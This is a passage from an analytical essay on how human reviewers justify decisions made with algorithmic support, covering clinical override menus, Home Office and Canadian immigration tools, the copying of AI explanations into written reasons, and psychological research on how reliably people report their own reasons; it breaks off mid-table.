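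Wright and colleagues counted 177 different coded reasons across their ten sites, which each offered between 3 and 100. Half of the reasons, 89, were unrelated to drug interactions. Seven sites offered at least one unrelated reason, often because they used a single list for every kind of medication alert, and some said their software allowed only one list. When an alert warned that two drugs might interact, a prescriber could answer "Patient is NOT pregnant" or "Barrett's esophagus", a condition of the gullet.

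Clinicians chose one of these irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times, or in roughly 4% of the overrides with a recorded reason. This is a rough minimum for careless answers, because someone who clicks at random will often pick a reason that happens to look sensible.

Missing options do more damage because the records don't show which reasons doctors would have chosen. The most used category was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions, but only five of the ten sites offered it. At the others, a doctor with the same intention had to choose another reason or skip the field. Only two sites had a code for an error in the data. At the other eight, the coded reasons could not show that a doctor had overridden an alert because the record listed a drug the patient had stopped taking. Comparing hospitals by their coded reasons would therefore mostly show differences in the options they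 offered.

In the kidney-disease trial, four of the five menu options were promises to do something later, such as repeating the blood pressure measurement, and the fifth was "other". Doctors chose one of the four promises in 661 of the 742 overrides. The researchers say this suggests that doctors had read and understood the recommendation and had clinically appropriate reasons to wait.

That may be true of many of them. But a doctor who thought the recommendation was wrong had no code for it and could object only in the text box. One typed "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the type of drug the alert recommended had caused a dangerous swelling. Another wrote "Does not have CKD", referring to the disease the alert was about. If the menu had included "Patient cannot take this drug" and "Diagnosis is wrong", the share of promises would surely have been lower, though these data don't show by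 how much.

The timing of the question mattered too. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, often before the patient and doctor had spoken. "Never met him yet. This field is too early," one doctor wrote. A promise to do something later was about the only answer that a doctor in this position could honestly give. (Whether the doctors then kept their promises is a separate matter.)

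The main trial also gives a reason not to treat an override as a rejection of the advice. Some doctors saw the alert, while the software ran it silently for a comparison group. Doctors who saw it placed orders in line with its recommendation in 49.9% of cases, against 34.6% in the comparison group. Yet they signed only about a third of the orders they began inside the alert. The researchers infer that the advice influenced what doctors ordered elsewhere in the software. The alert's record could therefore contain an override and a promise to review the chart, even though the patient received the recommended prescription.

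Frequent use of a catch-all entry can show that a list is inadequate. Home Office staff picked "not listed" so often during the IPIC pilot that the department's evaluation recommended changing the list of rejection reasons. A later guide still has a "reason not listed" entry, with an optional text box. The Home Office redacted all the other reasons on that list, so outsiders cannot judge what is missing from it.

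Privacy International infers that officials review IPIC's recommendations superficially, partly because the reasons in the files it has seen concern clear-cut obstacles, such as the lack of a travel document. Superficial review would produce such files, but so would a menu made up of clear-cut obstacles. An official who spent an hour weighing someone's mental health against the risk that they would abscond might find no matching entry and choose "not listed".

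Free text avoids these problems, but it can expose sensitive information, and somebody has to read it. Wright and colleagues decided not to collect it from their ten sites, partly because they had found in earlier work that such entries frequently contained confidential patient information and sometimes passwords. Two researchers could sort the 98 comments from the kidney-disease trial by hand, but no hospital would do that for a million overrides.

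### Sentences written in advance

The second tool in Privacy International's complaint drafted the decision rather than just offering a menu. The Home Office fits GPS ankle tags to some people on immigration bail, mainly people it may deport after a criminal conviction, and reviews each case every three months. From November 2022, it used the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, a rule-based scoring system, in these reviews. The official entered the person's reference number, checked the details that the software filled in, and added information about health problems, missed appointments and failures to charge the tag. The tool assigned a "harm score", which set a minimum period on the ankle tag. It then recommended either keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner.

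Officials received a completed review form along with the recommendation. For a move to the handheld tracker, the standard text included the words "I have decided it is proportionate", with a reference to the person's offending history. Under the training guide, officials were to add this text themselves if the software failed to produce it. They would therefore submit the same sentence whether or not they had considered proportionality. The form also had room for comments, but the guides suggest using it for facts that the tool had not filled in.

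Under the guides, officials had to consider whether the person still needed monitoring. But the tool could not recommend ending it, and none of the forms that Privacy International obtained covers that outcome. Officials had ready-made text for keeping someone on a device but would have had to write their own to take someone off it. The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews in just under three months of 2023 and ended monitoring in 0.9% of cases.

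The law obliges the Home Office to monitor people in this group unless doing so would be impractical or breach their human rights, so that rate might have been low with any form. This weakens Privacy International's use of the rate as evidence of defective review. A fairer test would compare it with the rate in reviews that officials did without the tool.

The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved time. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter in which the department told a tagged man's solicitors that officials had used a support tool in his review. The date of that review is redacted in the complaint, so the review may have happened before August 2023. But the department's January 2025 bail policy still mentions such a tool.

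Canada's immigration department gives visa officers stock wording without recommending an outcome. Its Excel-based tool, Chinook, displays many applications as rows so that officers can work through them faster. It includes a notes generator with standard refusal reasons, such as that the officer is not satisfied the applicant would leave Canada at the end of the stay. Officers select the wording, can edit it, and transfer it to the department's permanent case system. The department says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and that officers make every decision.

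Stock wording is quick to use and helps officers cite the correct legal test. Two applicants with the same problem should arguably get the same sentence. But applicants and their lawyers receive refusals that could fit thousands of people, and they can't tell whether the officer chose the sentence before or after studying the applicant's bank statements.

Canada's Federal Court has been reluctant to examine how officers come to write the reasons they give. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant for a work permit objected to the use of Chinook. The court found that an officer had made the decision and that its own task was to assess whether the decision was reasonable on the record. On this approach, stock wording is a problem for the department only if it fails to justify the result.

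### Who reads the reason

What reviewers write probably depends on who they expect to read it, though none of these studies tested this by varying the reader. The doctor who typed "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" into the kidney-disease alert (a BPA is a pop-up alert) was evidently writing to whoever ran the software. The Saudi researchers suggest guaranteeing doctors confidentiality when the hospital analyses their reasons, presumably because doctors who fear blame will stick to safe phrases.

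A reviewer's reason sometimes never reaches its intended reader. In hospitals, a prescriber's reason can save the pharmacist a phone call to check that the order is deliberate, but Wright and colleagues note that these reasons rarely reach pharmacies outside the hospital. They also found that prescribers chose "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician" when the software did not necessarily notify either. These choices are dangerous as well as uninformative, because the prescriber may believe that a colleague is checking the drug interaction when the colleague does not know about it.

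IPIC's rejection reasons are meant for the team that maintains the rules. That team may need only a short code, since it can look up the data behind the case. The person the recommendation concerns is much less likely to read them. The Home Office has no privacy notice specific to IPIC, and the lawyers at Duncan Lewis found traces of the tool only by searching files the department had released to their clients on request. An official choosing from the menu has little reason to think about how the entry would read to someone in detention.

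Designers can also use the form to invite criticism that reviewers might not otherwise record. One of the coded reasons Wright and colleagues collected was "This alert is NOT useful", which let prescribers complain about the software with a single click.

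## How does the system's own explanation end up in the reviewer's justification?

The software often displays an explanation beside its recommendation, so a reviewer filling in the reason field can reuse that wording. This is quick, and the result looks more specific to the case than most menu entries. But software has already converted the explanation from one form to another before the reviewer reads it, and each conversion can change its meaning.

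### From a score to a sentence about a person

Suppose the invented benefits office receives a claim from a man who has moved twice in a year. The statistical model outputs only a score, 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.60. A second program, such as SHAP, lists the factors behind the score and ranks the address changes first. A language model then rewrites the list as prose, because the supplier thinks staff dislike decimals. The officer reads this explanation, holds the payment and fills in the reason field.

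| Stage | Output in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Statistical model | 0.64 |
| Attribution method | Two address changes in 12 months: +0.21 |
| Language model rewriting the attribution | The claimant's frequent changes of address increased the risk score. |
| Officer's free-text reason | Frequent moves suggest concealment. Payment held. |

The attribution shows only that the two address changes raised the model's score by 0.21, but in the written justification the officer accuses the man of hiding something.

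The man's address changes do not show that he concealed anything. In the past claims used to build the model, address changes were associated with errors, but this may be because people who move miss the letters asking them to update their details, or because investigators checked frequent movers' files more closely. Neither explanation involves concealment. Even if concealment explained most of the past cases, the officer would still need evidence about this man, such as a tenancy agreement for a flat he says he never lived in.

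The word "frequent" was added in the rewriting. Two moves in a year might be unusual for a pensioner and ordinary for a 22-year-old in shared houses, and the attribution contains no judgement about that. The officer then added a motive. A more accurate entry would have been "Held because model scored 0.64, mainly for two address changes. Nothing on file explains the moves. Tenancy details requested." A tribunal might think this a poor reason to stop someone's money, but it could at least see the reason.

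Turning an attribution into smooth prose can also make it less informative. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages and used an attribution method to find the parts of the passage that most influenced each answer. They expressed the result either with a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") or by having another language model rewrite it. A separate model then used the explanation to predict how the original model would answer a different question about the same passage. The template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while the fluent rewrite raised it by about 2.

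Human readers might get more out of the prose than a language model did. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people found a prose version more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. Their understanding of the model usually improved too, but how often they agreed with it did not change.

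### Explanations that do not match the model

A system's explanation is faithful if the inputs it names are the ones that affected the score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. The officer can judge only plausibility. "Two address changes" will sound right to anyone who has worked on fraud, regardless of how much the model relied on it.

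Many attribution methods test a model from outside, without examining its internal workings. As Sun describes, some delete or mask an input and measure how much the output changes. LIME, another common technique, fits a simple model that imitates the complex model on cases similar to the one being explained. SHAP averages an input's contribution over different combinations of the other inputs.

Averaging can mislead when one input's effect depends on another. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to claims with both an address change and a shared bank account, and 0.40 to all others. For a claim with both, if SHAP adds the address change first, the score stays at 0.40, so the contribution is 0. If it adds the address change second, the score rises by 0.50. The average is +0.25, and the same calculation gives the shared account +0.25. These contributions add up correctly (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.90),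 but they don't show that each input raises the score only when the other is present.

The officer then learns that the shared account belongs to the claimant's sister. She subtracts 0.25, gets 0.65, and keeps the hold because 0.65 is still above the threshold. But without the shared account, the model would have scored the claim 0.40 and not flagged it.

Some critics think such problems make after-the-fact explanations close to worthless. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out their case before answering it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model as well. One study found that explanation methods could produce reassuring output even for untrained models. Other critics point out that even an exact account of how a model reached its output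 would not show that the output was right.

A language model may explain its own recommendation without using an attribution method. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a system in which GPT-4 assessed applications to a competition. For each criterion, it generated step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, then a percentage for how likely the application was to meet the criterion. The researchers warn that the reasoning is "not a trace of actual decision-making". The text does have some influence on the percentage, because the model generates the percentage partly from it. But a second run on the same application could produce a different rationale and a different percentage.

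Whether a model explains itself before or after answering seems to matter. In Hong and Roth's test, reasoning that a model wrote before answering improved predictions of its later answers by 18 to 24 points, while explanations it wrote afterwards improved them by only 3 to 4. But one model's reasoning also improved predictions of other models' answers, by 18 points on average compared with 24 for its own, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage, and the result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks.

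Hatherley and colleagues reply to critics that an explanation can be useful without being exact. They argue that human experts often can't reproduce the process behind their judgements either, yet people still rely on the experts' explanations. They cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI they worked with highlighted the image areas that had influenced it. The radiologists became more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how changing a model's inputs would change its output.

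This is a good defence of using explanations to direct attention. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and see whether it contains a lesion. The benefits officer can check "declared earnings below employer's figure" in much the same way, because the payslips are in the file. She can also confirm that the man moved twice, but the file may not show whether the moves matter.

Hatherley and colleagues also think explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, if doctors combine them with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. An officer could similarly write a note giving the model's score, how often claims with that score turn out to be wrong, and what she checked herself. Such a note would clearly label what came from the model, whereas "Frequent moves suggest concealment" presents the model's pattern as the officer's own finding.

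### What explanations do to decisions

An explanation can also change the decision that the reviewer then has to justify. Lane and colleagues tested this with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social-impact start-ups. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 real entries to a global health competition. Only some were working reviewers, as 72 had experience of the organisation, mostly as judges or staff, and 156 were students and recent graduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or its recommendation with a written rationale. Each entry had a countdown of two and a half minutes.

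Unaided evaluators agreed with GPT-4's recommendation 54% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the recommendation and 75% for those who also saw the rationale. Most of the shift therefore came from the recommendation itself. But the rationale made a clear difference when GPT-4 proposed rejecting an entry on a subjective criterion, such as overall quality. Unaided evaluators rejected 24% of these entries, those who saw only the recommendation rejected about 44%, and those who also saw the rationale rejected about 56%. When GPT-4 proposed rejection on a factual criterion, such as the lack of a prototype, the rationale had no detectable extra effect. A plausible reason is that people can check whether a prototype exists more easily than they can check a confident paragraph about quality. Experienced evaluators were about as susceptible as students.

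The additional agreement did not lead to better choices. In the 2025 conference version of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), both groups with AI outperformed unaided evaluators, but the rationale did not improve quality further. The earlier version found an improvement only from the bare recommendation. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that a newer version again finds an improvement only from bare recommendations, and that evaluators with rationales rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI, but none finds that adding a rationale improved choices.

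The newer version attributes this to evaluators reading the text instead of checking the entry. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) has more direct evidence of this from eye tracking. When a prototype scheduling tool explained its advice, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. They liked having explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted.

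Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online to predict whether someone earned more than a set amount or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been correct, whereas an officer who holds a payment may not find out for months, if at all.

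In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), explanations did raise overall accuracy, by about 3 percentage points. The researchers asked 240 people, none of them professional car dealers or appraisers, to judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs and specifications, and the researchers selected the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. People followed correct advice in 69.9% of cases without explanations and 74.6% with them. They corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

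So the explanations helped, apparently by making people agree more with advice that was usually right. Whether they would help elsewhere depends on how often the system is right. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance by *d*, whether the advice is right or wrong, and the system is right in a share *p* of cases. Accuracy then changes by *dp* − *d*(1 − *p*), or *d*(2*p* − 1). If acceptance rises by 5 points and the system is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If a fraud model's flags are right only 30% of the time, the same increase lowers accuracy on flagged claims by 2 points.

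Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. This made them less likely to correct wrong advice, with the rate falling from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants treated agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. An officer might similarly see three factors listed under a benefits flag as three independent pieces of evidence.

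Some of the most quotable figures in this field are weaker evidence than they seem. The SmarterArticles blog post *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only a confidence figure. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August they revised the paper, removed the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences in error correction between types of support narrowly missed statistical significance.

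The instructions reviewers receive for using the AI's output may matter as much as the output's format. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which working loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The experiment concerned scrutiny in general and does not show what explanations contribute.

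### Explanations that reviewers choose not to read

An explanation can reveal something the reviewer would rather not know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real loans of $10,000. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports 2,512 participants, all recruited online. The participants looked at pairs of unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI rated low risk and the other high risk, and could follow the AI's recommendation or approve both loans.

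When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override it, even though its recommendation was more profitable. This is a benefit of providing explanations, since the risk rating alone would not have shown participants the problem.

In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see its explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to seek the prediction, but also more likely to avoid the explanation. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants with neutral pay. The gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, which suggests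 that they were avoiding evidence of discrimination in particular.

A loan officer who skipped the system's explanation could sincerely write "high default risk" and not mention race, although race might have affected the score. A lender could make such cases easier to detect by logging whether the officer opened the explanation.

Chan's second experiment found another reason people pass up useful explanations. The AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then found out that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that a rating based on the gap would be unreliable. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan led them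 through this reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

The benefits officer who finds the sister's letter is in the same position. The letter shows why the bank account is shared, but she needs the system's explanation to know whether the shared account caused the flag. If she thinks the letter settles everything and never opens the explanation, her justification will leave out whether the shared account caused the flag, which is what developers would most like to know.

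### Measuring how much a reviewer copied

One simple measure of copying is the share of word sequences in the justification that also occur in the system explanation. Take sequences of three words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and suppose that the explanation on the officer's screen is "The claimant changed address twice in the past year." It contains seven such sequences, starting with "the claimant changed" and ending with "the past year". Three officers might write these justifications:

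| Justification | Three-word sequences | Also in the explanation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant changed address twice in the past year. | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Hold. The claimant changed address twice in the past year and did not tell us. | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Hold. Frequent moves suggest concealment. | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The officer with 0% overlap took her only fact from the screen, reworded it and added an unfounded motive. The officer with 54% overlap had to search the man's correspondence to find out that he had not reported the moves. An officer could have pasted the sentence with 100% overlap in two seconds, or could have checked both tenancy agreements and seen no need to rephrase a correct statement. High overlap suggests where the wording came from, but it does not prove that the officer didn't think. Looking for facts in the justification that are missing from the explanation,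 such as "did not tell us", and checking them against the file would be more informative.

An overlap figure also needs a baseline, because people describing the same case will share some words anyway. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 online participants complete two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared every text with the suggestion for its task, including texts by people who had never seen it. One of their measures, the Jaccard similarity, is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. It averaged 0.108 with the suggestion and 0.093 without it, so most of the similarity would have occurred without the suggestion. The increase was clearer where the AI supplied a complete answer (from 0.104 to 0.128) than where it offered bullet points.

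Welzel and Vincent call this "adoption" and reserve "over-reliance" for cases where someone has shown that it does harm. A benefits office could create a similar baseline by hiding the explanation on a random sample of claims and comparing the officers' reasons with the explanations they had not seen.

Random assignment can also separate borrowed arguments from those the reviewer would have made anyway. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate a policy with the help of an AI agent and recommend whether to continue it. The task was an exercise, but Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that the participants were professional analysts working with Claude Code. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, there were two defensible options. A coin flip determined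 which one the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, so a reader who saw only the written justifications would have little idea that an AI had been involved. The arguments were respectable, and some participants may have thought them through and agreed. But if the coin flip had made the agent argue for the opposite option, many of them would probably have defended that option with equally respectable arguments.

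### Justifications that software drafts

A language model can also write the justification for the reviewer to sign. Suppose the benefits office adds a "Draft reason" button. The officer clicks "hold", and the software writes, "Having reviewed the claimant's circumstances, I consider that two changes of address within twelve months warrant further enquiry." She signs it without changes. The Home Office's tagging tool did something similar with a fixed sentence about proportionality. Anyone who saw several of those files could notice the repetition, but a language model can word the justification differently in every file.

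Police forces already use software of this kind. Axon's Draft One turns body-camera audio into a first draft of the police report, which the officer edits and signs. Since January 2026, California has required police agencies to disclose when AI helped to write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final version. A police report mostly recounts events, whereas a written justification gives the reasons for a decision, but the rule about drafts would suit both. If the benefits office kept its drafts, an auditor could compare them with the signed text to see what its officers had added or struck out.

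The drafting software has the file, the score and the button the officer clicked, but it may have no access to her reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three abilities that people tend to confuse when considering language models as accounts of human decisions: predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining what produced it. A model that receives a decision and writes good reasons for it has demonstrated only the second. Wang suggests testing for the third by, for example, withholding or swapping the decision and checking whether the account still fits.

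The office could try this on fifty old files. For each file, the software would write one justification for the officer's decision and another for the opposite decision, and experienced staff would try to pick the one that matched the real decision. If they could not, the drafts would be no evidence of why officers decided as they did. Even if staff picked correctly, they might just be recognising the stronger case, so the result would not show that the draft contained the officer's own reason.

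Using a language model for drafting carries less risk if the officer writes her reasons first. In the original invented case, the model could turn her two lines about the payslips and the sister's account into a polite letter telling the claimant why the office has released the payment. The office would keep the two lines on file with the letter so that a later reader could see which facts came from the officer.

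## Can reviewers tell why they decided as they did?

An officer who writes her reasons without drafting software may still be wrong about why she made a decision. She could sincerely write that she held a payment because of an earnings gap when she had already decided to hold it because of the score of 0.82. Psychologists were studying this kind of mistake, mostly in shoppers and students, decades before benefits offices had scoring models.

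### Naming the causes of one's own behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

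In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students replied that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. About a third agreed, when prompted, that the word pairs had probably affected them. But for some answers, far more students said the pairs had influenced them than could actually have been influenced.

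People also named causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

In the experiment closest to a reviewer's work, women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, praised her academic record, reported that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. The experimenters measured the actual influence by comparing the ratings of readers who had and had not been given each detail. They also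 asked outsiders who never saw the file to guess how such details would affect their own ratings.

| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with actual influence | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers correctly identified what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual influence (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match). On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson infer that the readers, like the outsiders, were judging what would plausibly influence such a rating. Their reports were right when the plausible cause happened to be the real one.

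On this view, a correct report of one's own reasons shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A benefits office could test an officer's justifications by giving a colleague a one-line summary of each claim and asking him to guess what influenced her decision. If his guesses are as accurate as her justifications, the justifications may still be useful to claimants, but they don't show that she knows her own thinking better than he does.

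### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test people's explanations of individual choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, handed participants the one they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

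Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps they reported noticing only afterwards brings the figure to at most 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed swaps somewhat more often than those with two or five seconds, but they were no better at spotting swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones.

Three raters compared explanations given after a swap with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which. They found the two sets about equally emotional, detailed and confident. Some participants praised features that only the swapped-in face had, so these could not have been the reasons for their original choice. A few instead described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

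The effect also occurs with foods and drinks. When Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas in *Magic at the Marketplace*, people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) summarises earlier work in which many participants missed such swaps even after researchers accounted for participants' attention and engagement.

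Preferences among faces and jams are matters of taste, with no file to consult, but an officer who had released a payment because the payslips matched could look at the payslips again. The experiments are more worrying for explanations that an office collects late. Suppose a clerk wrongly records that an officer held a payment, and three months later the complaints team asks the officer why. She might find two address changes in the file and give a confident, detailed account of a decision she never made. Johansson and colleagues' raters could not tell such accounts from real ones by tone or detail, and a complaints team probably couldn't either.

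### When people's reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that people can report what they were paying attention to if they are asked while it is still in short-term memory. They make errors when asked about something they never paid attention to, because they then have to infer an answer. A shopper who never thought about the order of the stockings has no memory of its influence. In the film experiment, a viewer could remember hearing the saw, but not how she would have rated the film without it.

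Ericsson and Simon cite experiments in which the reports were very good. In one, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, and the reason was consistent with the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. The sorters were consciously trying out rules, so they already had their reasons in mind.

The officer noticed that the employer's return covered five weeks, so she can report that. She probably never considered what she would have done with a score of 0.31, so her answer would be a guess. This is a good argument for including the question "What did you check, and what did you find?" on review forms. The question "How much did the score influence you?" is more likely to lead her to theorize about herself.

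Ericsson and Simon also give offices reasons for caution. Repeated steps often become automatic and drop out of people's reports, so an officer who has handled thousands of claims may have less to describe than a trainee. Ericsson and Simon cite research on a creativity test in which people gave fewer or different ideas in writing than aloud, apparently because writing led them to evaluate and censor their answers. Reports are more reliable for what they include than for what they omit, so a justification that does not mention the score is weak evidence that the score played no part.

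Others have criticized the 1977 evidence itself. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that the pair's own data do not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded part of this, writing that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they themselves had picked situations in which they thought people would be wrong.

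The job-application correlations in the table are also imprecise. Each compares averages for just five details, so a value such as 0.14 is compatible with almost anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. We also can't tell from averages whether individual readers knew how their judgement differed from everyone else's.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that sceptics about introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that she compared four pairs and settled on the last, without knowing why the last one looked best. This may answer the sceptics, but it does not help much with written justifications, because a claimant who asks whether the score changed the decision is asking about a cause.

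Like shoppers, trained professionals can misreport how they reach their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of experiments in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave each piece of information. Slovic and Lichtenstein compared these statements with weights estimated from the professionals' judgements. All the studies that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies, though almost all found at least some match. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the match came from training. For example, a stockbroker who has learned that earnings matter can say so before looking at any company.

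### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

The usual way to estimate such weights is regression, which finds the numbers that best reproduce a person's decisions from the facts of the cases. Suppose an officer says that, in deciding whether to hold a payment, she gives an income discrepancy a weight of 60, missing papers 30 and the score 10. The office takes several hundred of her past decisions and codes three facts about each claim as 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether there was an income discrepancy (*D*), whether papers were missing (*M*) and whether the score was above 0.80 (*S*). The regression gives:

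Chance of holding the payment = 0.10 + 0.12*D* + 0.08*M* + 0.60*S*

She would hold 22% of claims with only an income discrepancy (0.10 + 0.12) and 70% of claims with only a high score (0.10 + 0.60). The three effects add up to 0.80, so each effect's share is its size divided by 0.80.

| Factor | Weight she reports | Fitted effect | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income discrepancy | 60 | 0.12 | 15 |
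| Missing papers | 30 | 0.08 | 10 |
| High score | 10 | 0.60 | 75 |

If these effects are real, the score influences her decisions far more than she thinks, and justifications that mostly cite income discrepancies would misrepresent how she decides. The office should still ask what she meant by 60, because she may have been describing how much a discrepancy ought to count under the benefit rules. The shares also depend on the coding, and would change if the office recorded discrepancies in pounds or set the threshold for a high score at 0.70.

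Nisbett and Wilson would also have the office ask the reviewer how much weight a typical colleague gives each factor. If that answer predicts her decisions as well as her account of her own weights does, she has shown only that she knows how people in her job are supposed to decide.

Researchers have found similar gaps between the factors judges name and those that predict their decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews several examples in which no algorithm was involved. American federal courts use tests of up to thirteen factors to assess whether two trademarks are confusingly similar, but only the similarity of the marks and the closeness of the products seem to affect the result. Judges setting bail said they considered criminal history, employment and local ties, yet appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment on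 bail, a rule using just two factors best described the decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

The trademark result is the most relevant to written reasons because the courts had set out their tests. But a rule that predicts decisions is not necessarily the rule people followed, and Wang notes that several theories of a choice can fit the same behaviour equally well. In the bail example, prosecutors presumably looked at the same charges and criminal records as the judges, so a judge who studied those records independently might often have reached the same answer as the prosecutor.

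### When the score repeats the facts

The same difficulty can prevent a regression from showing whether an officer relies on a score. Suppose the office replaces its statistical model with a points system that gives 0.6 for an income discrepancy and 0.4 for missing papers. One officer ignores the score and weighs the facts. Her chance of holding a payment is 0.10 + 0.48*D* + 0.32*M*, where *D* is 1 if there is a discrepancy, *M* is 1 if papers are missing, and each is otherwise 0. Another officer never opens the file and goes by the score alone, with a chance of 0.10 + 0.80 × score. Since the score is 0.6*D* + 0.4*M*, both officers have the same chance of holding a payment in every case.

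| Claim | Score | Officer who weighs the facts | Officer who follows the score |
|---|---|---|---|
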